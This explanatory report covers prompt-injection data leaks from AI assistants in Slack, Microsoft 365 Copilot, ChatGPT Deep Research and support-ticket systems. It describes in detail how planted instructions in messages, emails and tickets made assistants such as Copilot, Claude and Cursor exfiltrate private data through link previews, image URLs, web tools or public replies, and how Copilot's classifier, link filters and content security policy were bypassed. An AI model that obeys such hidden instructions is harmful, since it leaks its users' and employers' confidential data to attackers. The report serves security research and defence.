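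Slack's search limit would not have prevented this. The bot belonged to the private channel and had its own connection to the case file, so it did not need Slack's search interface to get the information. Slack also lets only the company that installed an app use its slash commands, the typed shortcuts that start an action. That restriction would not have helped either, because the intruder used no slash command, and Slack warns developers that external members can see whatever a command posts.

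The bot's developers might not have known that the channel was shared. A company can connect an existing internal channel to a partner, and a bot already posting there will continue unless its developers have programmed it to detect the change. Slack notifies apps when a channel becomes shared. It also marks externally shared channels in the data it sends to apps, but developers can confuse that mark with a similar one that also covers channels shared between workspaces of the same company. Apps can't rely on the channel's name, because each company may name it differently. An app has to combine two pieces of information to work out whether a user is an outsider.

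Before each post, a safer bot would check whether the channel includes outsiders. If it does, the bot would use only material already in that channel, or ask a member of staff to approve the summary. The check has to come first because each company can still read the earlier messages even if the retailer later stops sharing the channel.

### What Slack has changed since 2024

Slack still searches public channels that the person asking has not joined, a behaviour it defended in August 2024. It advertises Slackbot's direct access to all public information in a workspace as an advantage. This access is useful because employees often want an answer from a channel they did not know existed, but other protections have to stop an attacker from exploiting it.

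Slack calls these protections Slack AI Guardrails. It lists safeguards in how it assembles the model's input to reduce the risk of prompt injection, a filter on web addresses to prevent phishing, and checks on the format of the answer. The address filter is directly relevant to the 2024 case because both of PromptArmor's demonstrations ended with a malicious link.

Slack also has content safety filters, which by default are meant to block "prompt attacks" along with violent language and other harmful material. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) says these filters analyse users' queries with "high accuracy", but gives no figure. In an indirect injection, however, the user's query is innocent. The developer in PromptArmor's demonstration only asked for a key. Measures that apply to retrieved messages and finished answers are therefore more relevant. Administrators can switch off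 the content filters, for example because they block legitimate questions about security, without disabling the other guardrails.

Slack also lets administrators decide whether employees can share an AI search answer in a channel or direct message after reviewing it. The company promises records of who asked its AI systems what, which could help an investigator when citations are incomplete, as they were in 2024.

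Slack made larger changes to other companies' access to messages. On 29 May 2025 it changed its terms for apps, giving existing apps until 30 June to comply. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) announced tighter limits on how outside apps store, use and share data, and required companies that distribute apps commercially to do so through Slack's own Marketplace. Slack (2025) also limited apps distributed outside the Marketplace to one request for a channel's history per minute and at most 15 messages per request, or 21,600 messages a day. Existing installations had until 3 March 2026.

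Cyprus Mail (2025) carried a Reuters story on a report that Slack had blocked other software firms from searching or storing messages. Kemple, who works for Slack, wrote in *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* that the change was meant to protect customers from "bulk data exfiltration by unvetted third-party applications", and that companies building apps for their own use faced no new restrictions. The change also affected businesses that had built products on copies of Slack messages. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) pointed out that many customers had relied on such copies. Glean, which sells workplace search, now has to search Slack live. Its *Technical reference* states that its Slack connector neither indexes nor stores message content.

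Slack replaced copying with the Real-time Search API, which became generally available in February 2026 together with an MCP server for Slack. The AI Economy (2026) reported that more than 50 partners had built on the two tools in the four months after Slack introduced them. Apps may pass the messages they find to a language model but may not keep them or use them for training. Because the search is live, an employee who loses access to a channel also loses it in the connected assistant.

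Live search reduces the damage if someone breaks into another vendor's servers, because the vendor should no longer hold a copy of the company's messages. It does less to prevent prompt injection, since the model still receives whatever the search returns. Slack (2026) requires every app that uses the search to have access to public channels, but access to private channels and direct messages is optional and needs the user's consent. If an app has only the required permission, an injected message cannot make its Slack search return a private note. Once the employee also grants access to private channels, the app can again retrieve a stranger's post and the employee's secrets for the same question, as Slack AI did in 2024.

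In August 2026 Slack announced that someone who writes a Slackbot "skill", a saved procedure for the assistant to carry out, can create a link that lets a person in another organisation copy it. Slack suggests this for partners who work together in a Slack Connect channel. The recipient has to choose to copy the skill, which makes it different from an instruction hidden in a message, but the recipient's assistant then follows steps that an outsider wrote. A company that reviews new apps before installing them has the same reason to review shared skills.

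The guardrails cover only Slack's own AI features. Apps from other companies use those companies' models and protections, even when they get messages through Slack's search. If an employee connects Slack to another vendor's chatbot, Slack still checks which messages the employee may read, but the other vendor has to prevent its chatbot from putting those messages into a link.

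## 2024 to 2026: link previews remove the need for a click

The Slack AI leak of August 2024 required the user to click a link. When an assistant posts its answer as a chat message, a link preview can send out the same data without a click. Rehberger pointed this out in 2023, and over the next three years the problem turned up in a widely used Slack connector and in several combinations of AI agents and chat programs.

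### What happens when someone posts a link

After Slack's servers fetch a posted link to a page of text, Slack looks for a title, description and picture that the site's owner has labelled for use in previews, and displays them under the message. A link to an image can cause further requests. When Rehberger tested image links in 2025, three different Slack programs contacted the linked server, so it received the data more than once.

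The leak happens at the first request, before anyone in the channel sees a preview, so deleting the message a minute later would not help. The page does not need to exist. Most of the preview requests that Rehberger logged in 2023 were for missing pages, and the server recorded them anyway.

Some chat programs make the preview request from the user's device instead. *Link previews may lead to security vulnerabilities* (2020) listed Reddit among the apps that opened links on the recipient's phone, and Discord among those that used an outside server. TikTok and WeChat made no previews. The worry then was that a malicious sender could learn a recipient's rough location from the phone's IP address, or drain the phone's battery with a huge file. With AI assistants, the worry is that the assistant can write a secret into the link's URL.

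When Slack's servers make the request, a browser's content security policy, a web filter on the office network and a security program on a laptop are all of little use, because the employee's computer exchanges data only with Slack, which the company already allows. The company's network logs don't contain the attacker's address, so an investigator would have to find it in the message itself.

### Rehberger's warnings, and two settings

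Rehberger noticed the risk while building a chatbot for Discord. Embrace The Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots* (2023) explained that a model could summarise a conversation and add the summary to a link, which the chat program would then send out when it fetched the link to preview it. An appendix listed the requests that Rehberger's server received from Discord, Skype, Slack, Telegram, Signal and Microsoft Teams in April 2023. Telegram and Signal requested longer and longer fragments of the same address within a second or two, which suggests that they were fetching the link while Rehberger was still typing it.

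The 2023 post recommended threat modelling, human review and fewer permissions for bots, but offered no specific way to stop previews. Rehberger raised the subject again that December at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS*, the CCC's outline of the talk, lists previews first among the ways data can leak, ahead of Markdown images. The warning still did not spread widely. Willison linked to a new Embrace The Red post about previews on 21 August 2024, the day after PromptArmor published the Slack AI leak, and wrote that he hadn't thought about this kind of leak before.

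Embrace The Red's new post was about Slack apps, and this time it included a remedy. When an app posts a message, it can use the `unfurl_links` setting to control previews of text pages and `unfurl_media` to control previews of images, video and sound. A developer has to switch both off to prevent all previews. Slack's documentation confirms that Slack will then not fetch the link.

Turning off previews is easy and reliable because it works whatever the model writes. But an app has to send the settings with every message, and a developer may add them to the function that starts a conversation and forget the one that posts replies. The link also stays in the message, so data can still leak if someone clicks it. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists previews and clickable links as separate routes, and advises developers to stop automatic previews and to avoid displaying links to untrusted sites.

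### CVE-2025-34072: a connector with no one to repair it

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with several example connectors, including a Slack server that let agents read channels and post messages. The server did not send the two settings that turn off link previews, so Slack previewed any link an agent posted. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* (2025) describes two demonstrations. In one, a developer asked Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to analyse a source file that contained hidden instructions. The agent read a file of secrets on the developer's computer and put them in a link that it posted to Slack.

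In the other case, a user of Claude's desktop app asked it to summarise a document for colleagues in a private channel. Following instructions in the document, Claude copied the latest message from a different channel into a link and posted the link in the private channel. When Slack fetched the link, it sent the message to Rehberger's server.

Link previews could leak data to an outsider's server even if an administrator limited this MCP server to posting in a single private channel, because the preview could send out anything contained in a posted link. An administrator who expected only colleagues to see the posts might reasonably have let an agent post there without asking. Most AI products asked users to confirm such actions by default, but Rehberger thought many people were gradually switching the confirmations off.

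Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the server, so it would receive no more fixes. It is unclear whether the report prompted this, since Anthropic retired many of its example connectors at about that time. Anthropic did not object to Rehberger publishing the flaw. The server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week, so Rehberger inferred that there might be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. That estimate is loose because the count includes repeat and automated downloads.

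The flaw was added to the public register of vulnerabilities on 2 July 2025 as CVE-2025-34072, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes that score to the security company VulnCheck and includes no score from NIST itself. Rehberger scored the flaw at 7.5 (high). The scores may differ partly because VulnCheck's also assumes serious damage to the integrity and availability of other systems, although its *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* describes only data theft. Triage notes reproduced by GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, rate the technical impact as partial and list the attack as impossible to automate.

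No single score fits this flaw well, because the server leaks nothing by itself and the damage depends on what else the agent can open and whose text it reads. A bot that uses the server to post build results from trusted code is at little risk, but the higher score could be justified for an agent that reads customers' documents and the finance team's channels.

Companies that kept using the server had to repair it themselves or remain exposed. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025), an entry in a database that developers use to check their software, lists every version as affected and none as fixed. Rehberger published a change that adds the two settings to the functions for posting messages and replies, and found that Slack then stopped fetching the links.

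The other choice was to replace it. Rehberger advised using connectors made by the product's own vendor, because that vendor is more likely to maintain them. Slack now has its own MCP server, which can send messages to any type of Slack conversation. Independent developers have also written connectors. Playbooks' *Slack MCP Server* lists one whose owner can turn previews on or off, or allow them only for named domains. A list of domains has the same weakness as Bard's and Writer.com's lists in 2023.

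### PromptArmor's open test

In February 2026 PromptArmor tried to find out how common link-preview leaks were among agents that people use through chat programs. It set up a public web page that recorded preview requests and the data in them. Anyone could test an agent by having it write a link to the page in a chat. In one of the published examples, the page received a name and an API key.

A preview request identifies the preview program that made it, such as Slack's or Telegram's, but not the agent that wrote the link. PromptArmor therefore asked participants to claim their own entries in the log and say which agent they had used. Participants could also report agents whose links had produced no request. PromptArmor used these answers to chart the most common preview programs and show which combinations of agent and chat program leaked and which did not.

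Apostol reported in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* that the combinations that leaked data included Slack with certain bots, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. The Teams result is especially relevant to companies because their staff may build such agents to answer questions from internal files. PromptArmor has since closed the test, and some of the combinations it recorded may still be unfixed.

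The charts cannot show what share of agents leak, because people chose whether to take part. Those who had read about the risk and owned a popular agent were more likely to do so, and one person could add many requests to the log. PromptArmor also had to rely on participants to name their agents correctly. The number of requests also doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. The log shows that a chat service fetched a link, which is the last step of the leak, but an attacker would first have to get the agent to read hidden instructions and obey them.

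A chat service that previews one link from an agent will normally preview the next one too, so a single correctly labelled request is good evidence that the combination of agent and chat service was exposed in that participant's setup. Reports of no request are weaker evidence of safety, because another customer may have configured the same agent differently.

PromptArmor's main example is OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves and often instruct through Telegram. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw's standard Telegram configuration left previews on, so a link in the agent's reply could leak data even in a private conversation with its owner. The documentation for OpenClaw version 2026.2.25 also describes previews as on by default and gives the setting that disables them. Owners could turn previews off with one line in the configuration file, setting `linkPreview` to false for Telegram,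 but they had to know about the risk to look for this fix.

### Who should turn previews off

PromptArmor wants chat services to offer controls over link previews, and agent developers to use those controls or pass the choice on to their users. It also asks chat services to consider separate settings for individual chats, so that a company could have a channel where an agent can post safely. Rehberger puts more of the responsibility on whoever writes the connector, and argues that any AI tool that posts to a chat program should have previews off by default.

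Slack lets developers turn off link previews and suggests doing so for a language model's messages, but previews stay on by default. In guidance that Slack updated in April 2026, Kemple calls security "a partnership between developers and administrators". The same guidance suggests that companies always allow apps a few low-risk permissions, such as `chat:write`, which lets an app post messages. That is sensible for an ordinary app, but an agent that reads private files and outsiders' text can leak data just by posting a message, so an administrator has good reason to review that permission before granting it to such an agent.

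Customers have the least control over agents they did not build. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains that users can turn off unwanted previews and that owners and administrators can restrict detailed previews of links to other apps. Slack presents both as display choices, so neither is a safe substitute for the settings that stop the fetch. Checks by the agent's vendor may not help either. OpenAI, for example, checks the addresses its agents load, but the chat service makes the preview request.

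| Control | Who sets it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Both preview settings off in each Slack message | The developer of the app or connector | A click on the link, and any function that posts without the settings |
| Previews off in OpenClaw's Telegram configuration | The person running the agent | A click on the link, and other chat programs the agent uses |
| Previews only for named domains | The owner of a connector that offers this | Any listed domain where an outsider can read incoming requests |
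| Web filter or browser policy | The customer's administrators, or the website's owner for a browser policy | Every preview that the chat service's own servers fetch |

The chat service is in the best position to solve the problem, because it can identify which messages come from apps. If Slack stopped previewing links in those messages by default, the change would protect even customers who use connectors that nobody maintains, including Anthropic's. Developers of the many harmless apps whose users like previews, such as a bot that posts news stories, would have to turn them back on. Slack has so far kept previews on by default.

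Until that changes, a company can test each agent before giving it access to private data. An administrator can ask the agent to post a link to a web server that the company controls, with nothing secret in the address, and check the server's log. If a request arrives before anyone has clicked, previews are on. The company should repeat the test in every chat program where the agent works, and again after an update.

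## 2025: an email is enough to make an assistant leak

The August 2024 attack on Slack AI required an account in the victim's workspace and a click on a link. An attack by email requires no account, because anyone who knows an employee's address can send them text. In 2025 researchers demonstrated email attacks that needed no click either, first on Microsoft 365 Copilot and then on ChatGPT.

### A leak that still needed a click

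Rehberger had already used an email in early 2024 to make Copilot leak data. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, published that August, describes an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the user asked Copilot about the message, Copilot searched the mailbox for other emails and copied text from them into a link. The link looked harmless, but clicking it sent the text to Rehberger's server. In the demonstrations, Copilot leaked sales figures and the confirmation codes that Slack emails to users logging in. A shared document could also have delivered the instructions.

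Rehberger had expected Copilot to follow injected instructions, but was surprised that they could also make it run new searches. An attacker could therefore reach messages unrelated to the user's question. The attack needed a click only because Microsoft had, the year before, fixed the image leak in Bing Chat, as Copilot was then called.

On 17 January 2024 Rehberger reported one component of the attack to Microsoft, which closed the case the next day as low severity. Rehberger replied that the component would matter as part of a longer attack, got no answer, and on 10 February sent a demonstration of the full attack. Microsoft opened a new case three days later. By early July the demonstrations no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. Rehberger asked what Microsoft had changed, so that other vendors could learn from it, but Microsoft did not reply.

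### EchoLeak: from a mailbox to an outside server

Aim Security, a startup that sold protection for AI systems, spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, as Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. In January 2025 the company told Microsoft about several related leaks, which it named EchoLeak. The public register of vulnerabilities lists them as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives the first-hand account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), puts the events in order and proposes remedies, but it relies on published information and does not reproduce the attack.

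Copilot answers an employee's questions using the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot type into it. In Aim's attack, an outsider instead sends the employee an email that contains only text, so a mail filter has no attachment or malicious program to catch. The email stays in the mailbox, and the attack works even if the employee never opens it.

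Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, such as how the company's onboarding process works. Copilot's retrieval step selects the outsider's email as relevant and copies it into the model's input along with internal material. The model follows the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in its input and writing it into an image address. When the answer appears, the employee's browser automatically requests the image. The address belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses, and this service forwards the request, including the private data, to the attacker's server.

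At most, the employee would have seen a broken image in the answer. Aim also got Copilot to leave the email out of its citations, so a user who checked the sources would have found nothing that pointed to the attacker, as in the Slack AI case.

A zero-click attack can still fail. In Ravia's account, nothing happens until the employee asks a question that brings up the email, although Goldman described Copilot as scanning mail in the background. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists subjects the email might mention, such as onboarding, HR guides and leave of absence, which employees often ask about. Aim found that Copilot retrieved its email for questions on various topics, but it did not publish a success rate or know exactly how Copilot chose what to retrieve.

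The amount of data at risk also depended on the conversation. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's input, which included the chat so far, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's name. A lawyer who asked about annual leave halfway through a long chat about an acquisition could have exposed the terms of the deal, while the same question in a new chat might have exposed very little.

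### Four protections that failed

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and had given Copilot several protections. Aim got past four of them:

- An injection classifier examined incoming text and was meant to stop hidden instructions before they reached the model.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers.
- The same kind of filtering blocked images from outside websites.
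- A content security policy limited the servers from which the employee's browser could load images.

The classifier's task was the hardest. Ravia points out that injected instructions can take almost any subject, tone or language, and that developers have few good collections of real examples for training a classifier. People also routinely email colleagues to ask them to do things, so a classifier strict enough to catch every hostile request would probably block a lot of legitimate mail.

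The content security policy was the last defense Aim bypassed. Getting past the link filter had given Aim a one-click leak like Rehberger's. Getting past the image filter should have removed the need for a click, but the browser still blocked requests to Aim's server because Microsoft had not listed it. Aim then searched through the services on the listed domains, which Ravia describes as tedious work. The first usable one required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site, but the Teams service required no action from the victim.

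Bard's policy had failed similarly in 2023, when Rehberger found a Google service that would store whatever it received. Microsoft's long list covered whole families of servers run by different teams. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* later found that the list also varied with the site where Copilot was running, and concluded that the policy was not a reliable boundary there.

As far as Aim knew, no setting an administrator could change would have prevented the leak, so every company using Copilot depended on Microsoft to fix the flaw.

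### Repair, score and known victims

Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, but found related problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, and customers did not have to install anything. Aim waited for the repair before publishing on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the process had taken five months, a very long time for a flaw like this. He said this was partly because the problem was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

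Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected and was adding further protections. Aim knew of no victims either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its notes of 14 June, which GCVE reproduces. Microsoft was best placed to check, because Copilot and the Teams service both ran on its servers, but outsiders have to rely on its statement.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). VulnCheck also gave 9.3 to the flaw in Anthropic's Slack connector, but CISA's notes suggest that EchoLeak was more serious. The notes describe EchoLeak, unlike the connector flaw, as possible to automate and total in its technical impact. This seems right, since an attacker could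 have sent the EchoLeak email to thousands of Copilot users without knowing how each company had set up its assistant.

Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft has since let customers keep outside messages out of some Copilot answers, and that Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming mail. They propose going further by having assistants answer from internal sources unless the user explicitly asks for outside ones, and argue that EchoLeak would then fail "by design". In their table of defences, however, this measure is listed as unable to stop the zero-click leak by itself, unlike tighter control of web addresses, a strict content security policy and human review. The table is theoretical, so it remains uncertain whether the measure would be enough.

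The default would certainly have prevented the attack Aim demonstrated, because a question about onboarding would no longer have retrieved a stranger's email. It would help less with employees who deal with customers or suppliers all day, because they would constantly have to ask for outside mail, and each request would again expose the assistant to an attacker's message. The 2025 repair did not end the problem in Copilot either. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click leaks there.

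### Does "LLM scope violation" add anything to "confused deputy"?

Aim thought "indirect prompt injection" was too broad a name for what its email had done, so it proposed "LLM scope violation". Ravia defines this as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was the outsider's email, and the trusted data was the internal material Copilot had retrieved. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to reach files for it. The more privileged program is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

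Ravia argues that a more specific name can lead to a more specific defence. The example is the buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. After engineers gave a separate name to overflows in one part of memory, the stack, they developed a defence for that type called the "stack canary", a known value placed in memory that reveals an overflow when it changes. Similarly, a product could look for outside text that controls what happens to internal data, without judging whether the wording looks suspicious. Aim sold a product for this purpose, so it had a commercial interest in the category, but the reasoning is sound enough to consider separately.

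In a post with the same title as Ravia's, Willison (2025) saw no need for a new term. He wrote that EchoLeak was an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The underlying fault was still that a model cannot tell where text came from.

Willison is right about the cause, but the software around the model can often identify where text came from. Copilot's retrieval step, for example, can distinguish external emails from internal files. The term "LLM scope violation" highlights the point where the two are combined, and a developer could add a check there. "Confused deputy" is broader because it also covers unwanted actions that need no private data, such as the flight search Rehberger triggered in ChatGPT in 2023.

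But legitimate work often combines the same two kinds of text. If an employee asks Copilot whether a supplier's invoice matches the purchase order, it has to use an outside email and an internal file together. This differs from EchoLeak only because the employee gave the instruction. To tell the two apart, a check would have to establish whose request the assistant was carrying out, the question Hardy raised in 1988.

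The word "scope" can also mislead, because Copilot opened only what the employee was allowed to open. A review of access permissions would have found nothing wrong. The new term is a reasonable label for one kind of confused deputy, but it doesn't explain the failure any better than the old one.

### ShadowLeak: the request leaves from OpenAI

EchoLeak used the victim's browser to send the data. In September 2025 the security company Radware published *ShadowLeak*, which describes a leak that didn't involve the victim's browser. The leak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that OpenAI launched in February 2025. Deep Research spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and documents, then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail, and it has a tool for opening web pages. With both switched on, it had all three capabilities in Willison's trifecta.

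Radware's test mailbox included an ordinary human resources email with an employee's name and address, and an email from the attacker containing instructions for the agent. An attacker can hide such instructions from a human reader. The user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee process. The agent read both messages, then opened a URL that contained the employee's name and address and pointed to a server Radware controlled. It did not ask for approval, and nothing on the screen showed that it had contacted the server.

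OpenAI's safeguards made the attack harder. The agent refused Radware's first attempts, and it sometimes looked up a suspicious address in a search engine instead of opening it. Radware revised the email until the attack worked every time in repeated tests, but did not say how many tests it ran. A second Radware account, the threat report *ShadowLeak* (18 September 2025), says that a simpler version worked about half the time, which would still be useful to an attacker who can send as many emails as they like.

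OpenAI had been checking the addresses of images in ChatGPT's answers since December 2023. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could open itself, a way of contacting servers that OpenAI had added after it introduced the image check. The rule OpenAI described in 2026 for the pages its agents open covers this route.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. OpenAI confirmed the report to The Record (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*) and said it was continually making its models more robust against prompt injection. Radware had seen no sign that criminals had used the flaw.

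Radware tested only Gmail, but argued that the same attack would work through other sources Deep Research could read, including Outlook, Teams, Google Drive and the customer database HubSpot. This is plausible, because the agent would receive text from all of them and could then open the same web address. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that in September 2025 a Radware researcher told OpenAI about further ChatGPT leaks affecting Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, and that OpenAI fixed them in mid-December.

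### What a company can still see

Companies usually look for data theft by monitoring their own equipment. A web gateway records the sites that employees' computers contact, and security software on each laptop records what its programs do. ShadowLeak bypassed both because the stolen data went straight from OpenAI's data centre to the attacker. "If a corporate account was compromised, the company wouldn't even know information was leaving," Pascal Geenens, Radware's director of threat research, told Insurance Journal (2025).

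An investigator would have had a small chance of finding evidence of an EchoLeak attack. The employee's browser made the first request, so a gateway that logs full web addresses could have recorded it, including the stolen text. But the request went to a Microsoft Teams server, which a company that uses Teams has no reason to block and contacts all day, so the investigator would have had to know what to search for.

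Radware called ShadowLeak the first zero-click leak of its kind in ChatGPT to send data from the vendor's servers. Link previews had already leaked data from a chat service's servers, but they left the link in a message, which ShadowLeak did not. The attacker's email might still be in the mailbox, but it would only show that someone had tried to steal data.

| Case | What the victim did | What sent the data out | What the company's own network could record | Repaired |
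|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot email case, 2024 | Asked Copilot about the email, then clicked a link | The victim's browser | A request to the attacker's server | By July 2024 |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Asked Copilot a question about work | The victim's browser, through a Microsoft Teams service | A request to a trusted Microsoft server | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Asked ChatGPT to research the mailbox | The agent's web tool, on OpenAI's servers | Nothing | Early August 2025 |

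To investigate a leak like ShadowLeak, a company needs the vendor's record of what the agent opened. Before anyone connects a mailbox, it is best to ask whether the vendor keeps that record and will share it. Radware advises logging every action an agent takes, including who requested it and why. These records are especially important for security and IT staff, whose mailboxes may contain passwords, access tokens and discussions of open incidents.

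Logs help after a leak. To prevent one, Radware suggests removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but it considers this much less effective than monitoring whether the agent's behaviour still matches the user's request. At the time, Radware was inviting customers to test a product for protecting agents.

Radware also suggests giving reading and acting separate permissions and separate accounts. An agent that can read a mailbox but cannot open web pages cannot carry out this attack, however persuasive the email is. But if the reading agent can pass a web address to a second agent that opens it, the data can still leak. The separation also makes Deep Research less useful, because people use it to combine their own documents with information from the web.

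### Why EchoLeak changed minds

Little in EchoLeak was new. Researchers had been leaking data through displayed images since spring 2023. Aim's claim to the first zero-click attack is disputable, because Zenity Labs had announced in August 2024 that an outsider could take full control of Copilot with one email, Teams message or calendar invitation that the recipient did not have to open.

EchoLeak, which had no known victims, followed working demonstrations against Bing Chat, Bard and Slack AI. Reddy and Gujral undervalue those demonstrations when they write that people largely considered these attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. Ravia draws a better distinction between EchoLeak and earlier leaks, in which the user generally had to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or else the attacker could steal only a narrow range of data. With EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email and waited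 for the employee to use Copilot normally.

This made it much harder to treat the leak as a display bug or to blame the user. A company can train its staff not to open strange documents or click unexpected links, but it can't reasonably tell them not to ask Copilot about onboarding. Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw was that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He said a lasting fix would need a new design or strict controls around the model.

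Microsoft's response had also changed. In January 2024 it dismissed part of Rehberger's Copilot attack as low severity within a day. According to Gruss, it called Aim's findings "super groundbreaking". In June 2025 it published them as a critical vulnerability, even though it had already fixed the flaw and customers had nothing to install.

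## 2025 and 2026: support tickets carry instructions in and data out

Copilot and Deep Research did not reply to the attacker's email, so the attacker needed a web address to collect the stolen data. A support desk replies to the people who write to it, and that reply could carry the data instead. Many companies run a ticket portal, a website where customers, and often strangers, can describe a problem. Many also turn any email sent to a support address into a ticket. Staff read the ticket, now often with an assistant that summarises it and suggests an answer, and a public reply goes to the person who opened it.

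An attacker who can steer the assistant therefore doesn't need a server to receive the stolen data, because the assistant's reply in the same ticket contains it. On the company's network, the leak looks like a normal support reply.

### Support desks leaked before they had assistants

In 2017 the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire described Ticket Trick, a flaw that affected hundreds of companies. Services such as Slack let anyone with an email address at a company's domain join that company's workspace, after confirming the address through an emailed message. A support address is at the company's domain, but messages sent to it become tickets, and some support portals showed those tickets to outsiders. De Ceukelaire could sign up with the support address, read the confirmation message in the portal and enter the company's internal chat.

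In 2024 a teenage researcher known as Daniel found that an outsider could forge an email to join someone else's ticket in Zendesk, a widely used ticketing system, and read the whole conversation. Zendesk at first rejected the report because the attack relied on forging a sender's address, but it fixed the flaw that July.

Both flaws arose because software accepted an email address as proof of identity. Stricter identity checks can prevent that, but they would not prevent a leak through an assistant. The attacker can be a real customer who files a genuine ticket and receives a reply containing information they should not see.

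### Cato's demonstration on Jira Service Management

In May 2025 Atlassian, which makes Jira and the document system Confluence, launched an MCP server that lets outside AI programs read and change material in both. A month later Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), of the network security company Cato Networks, showed in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* how a support ticket could exploit the server.

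In their demonstration, an outsider used a customer portal to submit a ticket containing instructions. A support engineer then used Claude, connected through Atlassian's server, to handle the ticket. Claude followed the instructions, collected internal data that the outsider could not open, and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

The outsider never connected to Atlassian's server. Claude used the engineer's permissions throughout, so Atlassian's systems received only requests the engineer was entitled to make. Waizel and colleagues point out that a bot or an automated integration could take the engineer's place. The leak could then happen without anyone opening the ticket.

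Cato also found many companies with public Atlassian support portals through an ordinary web search. These companies accept tickets from strangers, but the search doesn't show how many had connected an assistant that could comment on those tickets. Cato gave no success rate for its attack either.

Two days before Cato's report, the project-management company Asana announced a bug in its own MCP server that exposed customers' data to other organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. A vendor can fix a bug like that, but Atlassian's server had no comparable bug, since it was meant to let an assistant read tickets, look up internal data and write comments.

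Atlassian leaves customers to manage the risk. In an undated note to them, it calls the use of AI programs with its products "a customer-elected action" and acknowledges that models are highly susceptible to instructions hidden in the data they read. It advises companies to give an AI program only the access it needs, log what it does, and require a person's approval before it changes anything. The note is about MCP in general and does not name Cato.

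Willison (2025) could not tell whether Atlassian had fixed anything, and found it hard to see what it could fix. A single connector could access private data, read tickets from the public and post replies to them, which together make up the lethal trifecta. Willison recommended requiring a person to confirm any reply an attacker might see before the connector posted it.

That is close to Atlassian's own advice, except that Atlassian leaves each customer to arrange the approval. A control in the connector would also protect companies that never read the note. Cato suggested blocking any MCP call that creates, adds or edits something, or at least raising an alert, and it sells a product that can do this. Blocking those calls would have stopped the demonstrated leak, but it would also stop the assistant from updating tickets, which is much of what makes it useful to a support desk.

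### Three leaks that began with an outsider's message

Between July and September 2025, three other cases followed the same pattern with different products. In each, the employee who triggered the leak worked outside the support desk and might not have expected to handle text written by a stranger.

The July case involved Supabase, which hosts databases for software developers. The security company General Analysis imagined a business that kept customers' support messages in the same database as private data. In this scenario, a developer asked Cursor, a programming assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reached the database through Supabase's MCP server, using a privileged role that bypassed the rules on which rows each user may see (Willison, 2025). A customer's message contained instructions, and Cursor carried them out as database commands.

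Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how Cursor leaked private data by copying it into a text field that the attacker could read. The access rules still limited the attacker to an ordinary support conversation, but that conversation now contained the private data.

In its documentation, Supabase advises developers to connect the MCP server to a development project instead of live customer data, and to use read-only mode if they must connect real data. Read-only mode would have prevented this leak because Cursor could not have written anything into the conversation. But Cursor would still have read the private data, and it has other ways to send data out.

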